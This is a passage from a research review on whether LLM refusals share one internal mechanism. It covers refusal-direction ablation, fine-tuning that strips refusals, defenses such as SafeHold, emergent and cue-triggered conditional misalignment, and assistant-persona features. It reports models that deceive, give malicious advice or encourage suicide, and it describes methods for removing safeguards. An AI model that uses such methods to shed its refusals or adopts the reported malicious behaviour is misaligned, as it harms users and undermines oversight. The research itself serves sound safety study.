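Mistral still complied with most physical-safety requests, but its score on every other topic was within three points of the original or higher. So even a fairly small model can lose most of one kind of refusal and keep the others, at least on these tests. If the prohibitions are linked, further training can undo the link.

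However, the added refusals covered the same topics as the tests. Mistral's cybersecurity refusals rose from 67% to 99%, so the model was learning new refusals as well as keeping old ones. A harder test would be to leave one topic out of the added data and check whether the model still refused requests on that topic.

Larger models may separate kinds of refusal more easily. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) steered three Qwen models away from refusing questions about Chinese politics. In an 80-billion-parameter model, political refusals fell from 92% to 24%, while the model still refused 99 of 100 harmful requests. In two 4-billion-parameter models, refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 78% and from 99% to 55%. The researchers suggest that small models represent different kinds of refusal in similar ways. If they are right, experiments on 7-billion-parameter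 models overstate how much removing one kind of refusal would weaken others in much larger models.

But the result for the large model came from the best of eight variants. The other seven lowered the large model's refusals of harmful requests to between 81% and 92%. The researchers then used that best variant on the small models, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Political refusals may also be easier to remove on their own, since developers could have taught them separately from refusals about harm. Steering doesn't change a model's weights, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning.

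Tian's team tried to preserve all of a model's refusals while it trained on harmful data. Their method, SafeHold, is meant for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. Alongside the customer's data, the company trains on eight fixed harmful requests paired with a standard refusal. The quantity that training minimizes is

L = L_customer + 0.6 × L_first + 1.0 × L_refusal

where L_customer is the usual error on the customer's data. L_first measures how far the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply have moved from those of the original model, and L_refusal is the error in producing the whole refusal.

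Tian and colleagues tested SafeHold on five models that can write code. The original models complied with 52% of malicious-code requests on average. After fine-tuning on 300 general harmful examples, average compliance was 95% without SafeHold and 23% with it. The protected models refused only 2.7% of harmless requests, so they were not simply refusing everything.

Protecting only the start of a refusal was much less effective. When the team kept L_first but trained only the first token of the refusal, harmful compliance averaged 62%. A model can begin by refusing and then comply anyway. After harmful fine-tuning without the defense, one model had at least a 90% chance of opening its reply with a refusal on 32 test requests, but it went on to produce harmful content on 22 of them.

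The eight requests came from a general collection but still protected refusals of malicious code, so protection can spread across topics much as damage does. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) describes restoring safety after harmful fine-tuning with a single safety example. Examples from different models worked about equally well, with differences of one or two percentage points. Such wide effects from so little data suggest that refusals share something that training can strengthen or weaken. SafeHold doesn't show that a model can lose one kind of refusal and keep the others, because it is designed to keep them all.

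Different kinds of refusal may share the link between detecting harm and refusing, rather than the detection itself. Tian's team trained simple classifiers on the activations of three models after harmful fine-tuning. Given one harmful and one harmless request, the classifiers could pick out the harmful one more than 97% of the time, although the models complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests on one test. This shows only that the information was still present in the activations, and the models may not have been using it as they did before.

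A weaker refusal signal can't fully explain the results either. Without the defense, the same fine-tuning raised the models' average refusal rate on harmless requests from 4% to 59%. If it had only weakened a general tendency to refuse, that rate should have fallen.

How developers teach refusals may also affect how easily those refusals fail. The bundling view is based on the idea that refusal training teaches nearly the same reply to every forbidden request, and some models behave this way. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that half of Llama 3 8B's replies to 1,000 harmful prompts began with "I cannot provide information". For harmless prompts, the most common opening began only about 1% of replies. In a separate test, a model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an arbitrary unrelated sentence.

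The team then trained three base models either on fixed refusals or on varied replies that explained what was wrong with each request. After further training on harmless data, the models with fixed refusals gave harmful answers to 75%, 87% and 80% of harmful requests, compared with 59%, 70% and 61% for those with varied replies. But the models with varied replies were also safer before the further training. Their rate of harmful answers rose by 30, 60 and 26 percentage points, compared with 26, 63 and 38 points for fixed refusals, so varied replies clearly held up better in only one of the three models. Because the further training used harmless data, the experiment doesn't test whether varied refusals would keep damage on one topic from spreading to others.

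## Whether refusal is one internal direction or many

Refusals on different topics often weaken together, though unevenly. One possible reason is that a model uses the same internal signal for all of them. Arditi and colleagues published the best-known evidence for such a signal in 2024. Researchers have since found many directions that affect refusal, and signs that recognizing harm and refusing are partly separate. Different refusals could therefore share the recognition of harm, the decision to refuse, or both.

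### The case for a single switch

Arditi and colleagues found that, in each of 13 chat models, removing one direction made the model refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Some models had learned to refuse through fine-tuning and others through preference optimization, so the result didn't depend on one training method.

These findings suggested that a single direction controls refusal, but the method could easily miss a more complicated structure. The team averaged over harmful prompts from four collections covering many kinds of harm, which produces one direction whether the model has one signal or several that overlap. The team also kept only the most effective of its many candidate directions, so the search couldn't show how many there are.

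Tests on Llama 2 also showed that a model can decline harmful requests without this direction. The team edited the weights so that the model could no longer represent the direction. Without a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation), the edited 7-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers to 80% of harmful requests. With Llama 2's default system prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, it gave harmful answers to 23%. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 63% and 4%. The team speculated that the edit disabled the model's usual refusals but left it able to follow instructions, including an instruction to avoid harm.

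### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues looked for a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six concern safety or content policy: general harmful requests, safety requests from a second dataset, hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice. Four concern requests the model can't sensibly fulfill because they leave out information, are ambiguous, need abilities it lacks (such as transcribing audio) or treat it as a person with a body and a past. The last comes from XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests that only sound dangerous.

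The team computed each direction as the difference between the model's average activations on 32 refused prompts and on 32 benign prompts, measured just before its reply. Cosine similarities between the eleven directions in Gemma ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. The team describes 0.4 to 0.6 as typical, but only 18 of the 55 pairs fall in that range and 26 are higher. The six safety and policy directions are much more similar to one another (average cosine 0.77) than to the four directions for unfulfillable requests (0.47).

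Sampling noise doesn't explain these differences, because directions computed from different prompts of the same kind had average cosines above 0.95. Topic doesn't fully explain them either, because each kind of refusal covered many subjects, and politics and law came up in all eleven kinds. The team also rewrote prompts so that the topic stayed the same but the reason for refusing changed, then computed new directions from them. In one case, it turned safety prompts into requests for things the model can't do. Steering with the new direction raised the number of refusals that cited the model's abilities from 6 to 26 out of 50. But two of the six rewrites had no such effect.

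A moderate cosine is hard to interpret because ten of the eleven directions used the same pool of benign prompts, and subtracting a shared average can by itself make two directions look similar. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the average activation, measured from a common reference point, is (1, 0, 0) for benign prompts, (0, 1, 0) for hate speech and (0, 0, 1) for requests with missing information. These averages are perpendicular, so the cosine between any two of them is 0. Subtracting the benign average gives (−1, 1, 0) for hate speech and (−1, 0, 1) for missing information. The dot product of these two vectors is 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine is 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5.

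All of this similarity comes from subtracting the same benign average. If that average were (2, 0, 0), the cosine would be 0.8. So a cosine of 0.5, or even 0.8, is weak evidence that two kinds of refusal share anything beyond a difference from benign prompts. The contrast between 0.77 and 0.47 is more informative, because the shared benign prompts can inflate both figures.

### What happens when the directions are added

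Joad and colleagues tested steering on 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each. In Gemma, adding any of the eleven directions at full strength raised refusals to at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of benign ones. They call this "a shared one-dimensional control knob". The one clear exception was in Qwen, where the direction for missing information left refusals at about 50%.

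The effects are nearly identical partly because, at the strength chosen, the model refuses almost everything, which leaves little room for the directions to differ. At about a third of the full strength, the share of benign prompts that Gemma refused ranged from 38% with each of three directions to 82% with the one for professional advice. The safety and policy directions generally took effect at lower strengths than those for unfulfillable requests.

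The directions differed most clearly in the wording of the refusals they produced. In Gemma, refusals from the direction for requests that treat the model as a person all cited the model's limited abilities, while those from the direction for professional advice all cited safety or ethics. In one example, the direction for missing information led a model to answer a question about stealing money from an old lady by saying it didn't understand. This pattern was weaker in Llama, where the direction for treating the model as a person most often produced a safety refusal.

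### What happens when a direction is removed

If each kind of refusal depended on its own internal direction, removing a direction for safety refusals should leave most other refusals in place. Joad and colleagues removed one such direction and tested 47 prompts of each kind, all of which Gemma had originally refused. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each model still refused.

| Kind of request | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
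|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 0 | 11 | 4 |
| Hate speech | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Inappropriate topics | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Professional advice | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| General harmful requests | 11 | 15 | 2 |
| Safety requests, second dataset | 15 | 43 | 17 |
| XSTest | 4 | 30 | 6 |
| Missing information | 34 | 11 | 15 |
| Ambiguous | 45 | 49 | 28 |
| Abilities the model lacks | 45 | 38 | 28 |
| Treats the model as a person | 45 | 40 | 47 |

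Gemma's safety and policy refusals nearly disappeared, but it still refused between a third and a half of the unfulfillable requests. The results for Llama and Qwen look broadly similar, but they are harder to interpret because the team chose the prompts based on what Gemma refused. The other two models may never have refused some of them.

The collapse of safety refusals is surprising if each kind of refusal has its own signal, because removing one direction should leave part of the signals along other directions. Suppose the signal for hate speech lies along a unit vector h, and researchers remove a unit vector r whose cosine with h is c. Projecting out r turns an activation s·h into s(h − c·r), whose component along h is s(1 − c²). Removing r therefore leaves 75% of the hate-speech signal when c = 0.5 and about 41% when c = 0.77.

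In Gemma, the direction for refusing to give professional advice has a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the direction for general harmful requests. If the removed direction was about as similar to the advice direction, about 74% of the advice signal should have survived, yet refusals to give advice fell from 100% to 6%. A plausible explanation is that the separate signals feed a later step that all safety refusals need, and that this step uses the removed direction. The direction was removed at every layer, which would have disabled that step too.

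A refusal threshold could also explain the collapse. If most requests are only just above it, losing a quarter of the signal is enough to end many refusals. The calculation assumes that each signal is read along a single direction, which may also be wrong.

Another experiment by Joad and colleagues seems to point the other way. They removed the directions for eleven kinds of refusal one at a time, and tested the model on all eleven kinds together after each removal. In Gemma, removing any one of these directions ended at most about 14% of refusals, and for most directions under 5%. Removing a direction built from a deliberately varied set of prompts ended 81%. The team takes this as evidence for several directions with a common core.

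But a direction that fails to remove other refusals may just be ineffective. In Gemma, removing the hate-speech direction ended fewer than 1% of refusals on safety and policy topics, which included hate speech. If the direction controlled only hate-speech refusals, removing it should at least have ended those. Small choices in how the team built a direction also changed the results greatly. Removing the direction for general harmful requests ended about 2% of Gemma's refusals, while removing another, built from the same public dataset with a different rule for selecting prompts, ended 76%. In Qwen, removing five versions of a varied direction, built in the same way from different samples of prompts, ended between 17% and 64% of refusals, depending on the version.

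### A shared core of features

Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to look for what the eleven directions have in common. For each kind of refusal, they ranked the 16,384 features in Gemma's dictionary by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on answered ones, then kept the top 1,000. In a middle layer, any two lists shared between 767 and 977 features. The team also reports 893 features on all eleven lists, but this can't be right if two of the lists share only 767.

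The team describes a shared core plus a tail of features that appear for only a few kinds of refusal. Some tail features respond to particular subjects, such as anonymous threats or audio transcription. Others go with a style of reply, such as a short statement that the model doesn't understand. If each direction combines the same core with different tail features, that would explain why different directions can all cause refusals but change the wording.

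Some evidence suggests that the features affect behavior. Adding the ten highest-ranked features for any one kind of refusal made Gemma refuse most prompts, both harmful and benign, while adding random sets of features had a much weaker effect. It is less clear what the core represents, because GPT-4's labels for the features changed with the examples it was given. It labeled one core feature "harmful public messages" when given all the data, but "unsupported media formats" when given only requests beyond the model's abilities. Since the team read these features just before the reply, the core may have more to do with producing a refusal than with recognizing harm.

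Several directions can also each control refusal without belonging to different topics. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports regions of activation space, called cones, in which every vector controls refusal. A cone contains every combination of a few perpendicular vectors with no negative weights. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. This is evidence against a single refusal direction. But the researchers treat all the vectors in a cone as versions of one refusal concept, so a five-dimensional cone doesn't mean that the model has five kinds of refusal.

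### Two refusals inside Gemma

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared how Gemma 2 9B refuses harmful requests, such as how to make a nerve agent, with how it refuses questions about itself, such as what its system prompt contains. The internal directions that separated each kind of refusal from neutral questions had a cosine similarity of 0.25.

To check whether using the same neutral questions for both kinds of refusal had distorted this comparison, the researchers found a direction that separated the two kinds without using neutral questions. Harmful requests averaged 81 along this direction, questions about the model averaged −78, and neutral questions averaged 3, near the middle. So the model represents the two groups differently. But this is weak evidence about what they share, because the three perpendicular averages in the first illustration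 would produce the same arrangement.

Zeroing features gave stronger evidence. When the researchers zeroed 250 features associated with harmful requests in a middle layer, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 55%, but the model still refused every question about itself. Zeroing 250 features associated with those questions lowered refusals of them from 100% to 35%, while refusals of harmful requests fell only to 95%. Zeroing random features had no such effect.

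The selective damage was partly a change in phrasing. These percentages count soft deflections as refusals if they use certain phrases. In separate grading by a language model, formal refusals to questions about Gemma itself fell from 65% to 40%, while deflections rose from 35% to 50%. Only 10% of the answers were neither, so Gemma still disclosed little even though it mostly stopped refusing in the usual words.

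The separation was also weaker near the end of the network. In a late layer, zeroing the features for harmful requests also made the model more compliant with questions about itself. The most important of these features responded to apologies and warnings, while the most important ones in an early layer responded to content such as step-by-step guides and chemical reactions. Khindkar and Povarova interpret their results as favoring two distinct circuits, but the late overlap also fits an explanation in which the network recognizes different kinds of requests separately and then uses the same machinery to write refusals.

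Khindkar and Povarova also added the direction for harmful requests while the model was refusing questions about itself. The model kept refusing, but its use of safety language rose from 2.6 to 10.4 terms per 100 tokens. A random direction of the same size produced no increase. The list of terms included phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the rise reflects more formulaic refusals. These experiments used small samples, with 10 prompts of each kind to find the directions and 10 to 20 to test most effects. Questions about a system prompt are also very different from requests for malware or hate speech, so the experiment can't show whether prohibitions on different harms are separate.

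Only about 91 features are active on a typical token in the two researchers' feature dictionary, which is about the same size as the one Joad's team used. At 1,000 features, Joad's lists are long by comparison and may include many features that barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones, which could inflate the overlap.

### Signals for particular kinds of harm

Even if all safety refusals share a late step, the model could recognize each kind of harm separately. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* tests this in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of prompts for each of 11 kinds of harm. Each pair matched a harmful prompt with a benign one of similar topic and form, such as a plan for growing illegal cannabis in a hidden room and one for growing tomatoes there, so the categories did not all share the same benign prompts.

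For each category of harm, the researchers computed a direction at the last token of the user's request. They also computed a general harm direction using pairs from all categories, then removed it from each category's direction by projection, leaving a category residual. For example, if the general direction is (1, 0) and the hate-speech direction is (3, 4), the residual is (0, 4).

The researchers added each residual to harmless requests and asked each model whether the request could cause harm. Residuals for hate and adult content had the largest effects in all three models, while some others had almost none. The 11 categories ranked in a very similar order across models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. So some categories carry a signal of harm that the general direction doesn't capture.

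The residuals could also trigger refusals, but the models were less alike in this respect, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.80. A larger increase in harm judgments did not always bring more refusals. In Qwen, the hate residual raised the share of harmless requests judged harmful by 61 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1% of them. The residual for illegal activity raised that share by just 5 points but made the model refuse 7%.

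Each residual is perpendicular to general harm at the layer where the researchers added it, but most of them increased the general harm signal in later layers, and by more than random perpendicular directions did. This can happen because later layers transform the activations. Suppose a later layer computes general harm as the first number plus half of the second. The residual (0, 4) then contributes 2, although it contributed nothing in the earlier layer. Two signals can look separate in one layer and contribute to the same judgment in a later one. Such a structure could explain why removing one direction ended Gemma's refusals on so many topics.

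The same finding weakens any argument that relies on low cosine similarity alone to show separate mechanisms. The researchers measured only how much the residuals contributed to general harm, so the finding doesn't show that all kinds of harm end up in one signal. They studied three models of similar size and steered Qwen more strongly than the other two.

### Noticing harm and refusing

A model could represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that chat models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions. They studied versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2, whose chat formats add a few marker tokens after the user's request. They compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last marker token, just before the reply.

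Requests that the model handled wrongly were the most revealing. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model answered looked more like other harmful requests, but at the last marker they looked more like harmless requests that it answered. Harmless requests that it refused showed the opposite pattern. This suggests that the earlier position mainly reflects harm and the later one mainly reflects the decision whether to refuse, but the model might also have changed its assessment of harm between the two.

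To separate these possibilities, the team asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual link between harm and refusal, because the answer for a harmful request now sounds like agreement. For a harmless request to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

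The result for the harmfulness direction is persuasive, since a signal that only caused refusals should not make the model say "Certainly". The result for the refusal direction is weaker evidence because that direction makes words like "No" more likely, so the answer could stay the same even if the model's assessment of harm had changed. In slides about the work, Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2. But they also show that adding either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests, so the harm signal appears to contribute to the decision to refuse.

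How separate the directions look depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the directions in Llama 3.1 8B were most similar around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular in late layers. They found a similar structure in five model families. Of the three kinds of attack they examined that get models to answer harmful requests, one weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal strong, another weakened the harm signal but left the refusal signal active, and the third weakened both. During two of the attacks, the harm signal was strong once the model was writing the harmful answer, but by then the model had already begun to comply.

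Further training can also strengthen the link between the two signals, recognition of harm and refusal. Chua and colleagues trained two models so that both signals would rise together on harmful requests, and the average success rate of attacks fell to less than a quarter of its original level in each. This makes it plausible that ordinary refusal training does something similar, but doesn't show that it does.

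Refusal can fail while some recognition of harm remains, as happens in languages with little training text. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three chat models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of training text, such as English and Chinese, but only 43.9% in languages with little, such as Swahili and Khmer. An internal direction learned from the first group of languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in the second, usually with high accuracy. Adding more of that direction restored many refusals.

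However, the title of that paper overstates the case. Harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower along the direction, so the signal was present but weaker. The study also can't cleanly separate harm from refusal, so its harmfulness direction may be partly a signal to refuse. Aziz and colleagues computed that direction in much the same way as Arditi's team computed its refusal direction, and removing it in a middle layer ended nearly all refusals in one model and most of them in the other two.

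A harm direction measured at the last token of a request could mostly track how the request ends. In the data used for *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), 84% of harmful requests ended in a word, compared with 19% of harmless ones. In 71 of 75 training runs, the final token explained the differences measured along the harm direction. After the researchers allowed for this, the harm measurements still agreed fairly well between models trained in the same way, so there may well be a real signal. The closely matched pairs in the study of category residuals are less exposed to this problem than prompts drawn from unrelated collections.

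### What different refusals share

The case for a shared mechanism is strongest for the decision to refuse. Removing one internal direction ended most safety refusals in several models, including refusals whose own directions were only moderately similar to each other. The models more often kept refusing requests they couldn't fulfill, so the shared direction doesn't account for every kind of refusal. But the bundling view is about forbidden behaviors, and refusals of those do seem to have a lot in common internally.

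Models recognize different kinds of harm through only partly shared signals. The category residuals suggest that more specific signals feed into a general one. The post *harmfulness directions in olmo* similarly reports that in Olmo 3 7B, different kinds of harm occupy a structured space rather than a single direction. Zhao's team found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories than refusal directions do.

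This difference could explain why losing refusals on one topic can spread to others. A summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* suggests that fine-tuning often acts on the refusal signal that many topics share and leaves the more specific harm signals in place. Zhao and colleagues found that training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal assessment of harm. Tian's team had similarly found that simple classifiers could still pick out harmful requests after harmful fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could also weaken the link between one kind of harm and the shared refusal signal, which would make the damage uneven. This may be why removing cybersecurity refusals left privacy refusals unchanged.

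The explanation works less well for malicious answers to ordinary questions, which give the model nothing to refuse.

These experiments also can't show where the shared decision came from, because the refusal directions and features all come from models that had already been post-trained. Models may learn to recognize harm before refusal training, since Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, could read harmful intent from the activations of base models too.

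## Whether losing refusals and turning malicious are one failure

If safety training tied all forbidden behaviors together so that they fail together, a model that loses its refusals should also give malicious answers to innocent questions, and a model that turns malicious should also stop refusing harmful requests. Researchers can check this by causing one failure and looking for the other.

### Compliant models and malicious models

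Betley and colleagues found that losing refusals and turning malicious mostly occurred separately. Their models fine-tuned for compliance showed little broad misalignment, and their models fine-tuned on insecure code mostly kept refusing harmful requests. The main text of their 2026 article gives no rates for this comparison.

The two sets of training data also differed in how many of their examples were bad. yongzx reports in *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"* that only 2% of the compliant models' training examples showed the assistant going along with a harmful request, and the rest were benign. Every example in the insecure-code set was bad. A small share of bad data may not be enough to make a model malicious. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in sets of 6,000, GPT-4o became misaligned only once the bad ones made up about 25% of the health advice or 75%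 of the code.

The comparison shows that a model can lose its refusals and stay mostly benign, which is a problem for the idea that forbidden behaviors form a single cluster. It leaves open what more training on harmful compliance would do.

OpenAI's helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which never learned to refuse, is a more extreme case. It scored 7% on the misalignment test that Wang's team used. Its bad answers were limited to a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and the model was not broadly malicious. Betley's compliant models are stronger evidence against bundling because they started out with refusals and lost them. A defender of bundling can argue that the helpful-only model never formed the cluster, so it had nothing to break.

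For the opposite direction, from malice to lost refusals, the broadest evidence comes from *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Its researchers fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then measured eight kinds of bad behavior on questions outside the training topic. They express each change as a share of the room left for things to get worse:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

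If a model deceives in 60% of its answers before fine-tuning and 80% afterward, Δ is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Averaged over the datasets, Δ for deception was between 0.33 and 0.64 in seven of the eight models. The eighth barely changed on any measure. Refusal rates changed little, by −6.3 to +3.8 percentage points on average. Gemma 3 4B refused slightly more often after fine-tuning, although its Δ for deception was 0.58.

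These averages could hide larger drops in refusals of openly harmful requests, because they include many questions that no model had reason to refuse. In the most affected model, Ministral 3 14B, refusals fell by only 6.3 points, but Δ for dangerous content was 0.64. The test counts any safe reply to such prompts as good, whether or not it is a refusal. Much of the rise therefore probably came from prompts that the model used to answer safely without refusing and now answered harmfully, a change that a refusal rate doesn't measure.

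Answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons changed least overall, with Δ never above 0.18. This could be because malicious models still refuse the requests that developers forbid most firmly, or because they know too little to give a harmful answer.

### The same code for a different reason

The best evidence that the forbidden content itself doesn't cause broad misalignment comes from Betley's control experiment. The training data contains the same insecure code, but users openly ask for it, for instance to teach a class, and the model does not become broadly misaligned on the standard questions. If prohibitions were tied together and failed together, we might even expect this version to do more damage, because the model is carrying out an explicit request for something dangerous.

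Betley and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the intent that the replies imply. On this reading, fine-tuning teaches the model what sort of assistant it is, and the malicious answers follow from that.

The control doesn't work equally well in every model. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, repeated it on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and collected 400 answers from each fine-tuned version. The insecure-code versions gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the teaching versions 4.5% to 8.0%, so the teaching versions were, if anything, misaligned more often.

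Nadaf did find a trace of the expected effect in the first update of the weights. He calculated how far that update would shift the model toward misaligned answers on 75 groups of unrelated prompts. The shift was larger for insecure code than for the teaching version in 69% of the groups. But the difference was only about 7% of the shift common to both, and data from ordinary chats produced a larger shift than insecure code.

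This evidence comes from one fairly small model with little misalignment to measure. Betley and colleagues report that the effect grows sharply with ability, from almost nothing in weaker models to about 50% in GPT-4.1. A weaker model may also be worse at inferring why someone would write a given piece of code. Still, the argument from intent rests mainly on a few large models.

### A link through the assistant character

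If a model's behavior depends on what kind of assistant it represents itself as, that character could tie its good behaviors together. OpenAI looked for signs of this in GPT-4o by examining which internal features became less active after fine-tuning on bad advice. Out of about two million features, it took the 1,000 that had weakened most and strengthened each in turn to see whether the misaligned models improved.

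Seven of the ten features that helped most respond to instructional articles, answers in question-and-answer text, or advice ranging from risk assessment to peer support. The other three respond to sad news, quotations in official announcements, and legal or financial documents. None of the ten is labeled as a refusal feature.

The feature that had weakened most was also the most effective one for reversing the misalignment. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" feature because it is most active on the marker that opens each assistant reply and on web text that sounds like ChatGPT. Strengthening it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models while keeping their answers coherent. Strengthening any of the other nine features made the answers less coherent.

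Weakening these features in the original GPT-4o had much less effect. Many of the features that best repaired a misaligned model had only a limited ability to make an aligned one misaligned, whereas features for toxic or sarcastic characters could do both. So losing the helpful assistant character is probably not enough to cause malice unless a worse character replaces it. The experiment measured only malicious answers, so it doesn't show whether a repaired model would refuse harmful requests more often.

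Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, come closer to connecting refusal with the assistant character. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and compared each with a copy trained on good advice about the same subject. In all four, features for refusal, crisis response, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active together. Features for jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards), sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active.

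Strengthening a single weakened feature repaired much of the damage from bad medical advice:

| Model | Label of the strengthened feature | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Assistant role-claims | 22.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Safety consent warning | 20.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Polite uncertainty markers | 27.5% | 1.3% |

The features that worked have little in common except that they sound like a careful assistant. This fits a link through character better than a link through refusal. The result is weaker evidence that bad advice disables refusals, because the team measured the features on open-ended prompts, most of which don't call for refusal. A refusal feature can become inactive on those prompts and still respond strongly to a question about building a bomb. The team also sorted the features by hand, using automatically generated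 descriptions, and most of the features that shifted had no obvious connection to alignment.

*The Assistant Axis* studies the same character with prompts instead of fine-tuning. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three large open models to play 275 roles, from consultant to demon. They then computed the direction that separates a model's activations when it answers as itself from those when it plays other characters. The team also tried 1,100 prompts that assign the model a character who would probably go along with a harmful request. The models gave harmful answers to 65% to 89% of these, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they got the harmful questions alone.

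Steering the models toward the assistant end of the axis considerably reduced harmful answers, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. The steered models usually still engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer. For example, when Llama 3.3 70B was told to play a violent eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt polluting businesses, it proposed vandalism and cyberattacks before steering, and boycotts and reports to regulators afterward. The assistant character therefore seems to prevent harmful answers partly without refusing.

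The axis also matters when nobody has asked for anything harmful. In one long conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted away from the assistant end and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Preventing activations from drifting too far reduced the harm. A single direction therefore affects both compliance with harmful requests and harmful replies to a vulnerable user, and the view that safety training ties forbidden behaviors together requires this kind of overlap.

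However, distance from the assistant character doesn't determine how harmful a model's answers are. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from it, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues interpret their results to mean that leaving the assistant character allows harmful traits to appear but doesn't guarantee that they will.

This could count as a form of bundling. Post-training teaches one character to explain things clearly, give sound advice, stay polite and decline harmful requests, so anything that weakens the character could weaken all of these habits. But the habits would be linked through the character, without any need for a category of forbidden things. Ordinary instruction tuning would also account for much of the link, since the features OpenAI found concern explanation and advice far more than harm.

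The link needn't work equally in both directions. A model can stop refusing and remain a kind and competent assistant, as the helpful-only GPT-4o mostly did. A model that stops being the assistant should become both malicious and more compliant, but the evidence for this is weaker, because the insecure-code models mostly kept refusing. Perhaps the signals of harm a model picks up from an openly harmful request trigger a refusal directly, and the assistant character matters more when a request is ambiguous or innocent. No experiment has yet tested this by weakening the assistant feature and measuring refusals.

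### What an ordinary test can miss

Several results suggest that the two failures overlap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the helpful-only model suggested suicide as a side effect of being trained to answer everything. If so, teaching the model never to refuse also made it slightly malicious. The toxic persona feature that they link to emergent misalignment is also strongly active during jailbreaks that assign the model a character. Orgad and colleagues found that models with certain weights pruned gave less malicious answers after narrow harmful fine-tuning.

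The best argument for a partial link is that standard tests can miss misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that a fine-tuned model can look harmless on the usual questions but turn malicious when a prompt resembles its training data. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

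The team also diluted insecure code with helpful chat, or trained on helpful chat afterward, and it retested models trained on the teaching version. It compared answers to eight standard questions with answers to the same questions plus a cue:

| Fine-tuning data | Model | Cue | Misaligned, no cue | Misaligned, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
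| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4.1 | Answer as a Python string | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful chat | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | Near 0 | 0.4% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Material for a class | Near 0 | 7.1% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4o | Material for a class | Near 0 | 0.3% |

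The cues alone don't explain these answers. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when told to reply in Python, and GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code gave almost none when the prompt mentioned a class.

The result for GPT-4.1 weakens the argument from the teaching control. If the model had inferred only good intentions from the training data, mentioning teaching should not have made it behave worse. Instead, it gave sexist answers to a question about gender roles, so the insecure code apparently did some damage that the stated purpose hid but did not prevent. But 7.1% is far below the roughly 50% that Betley and colleagues report for GPT-4.1 after training on unexplained insecure code. Intent probably accounts for most of the difference, though the test prompts were not the same.

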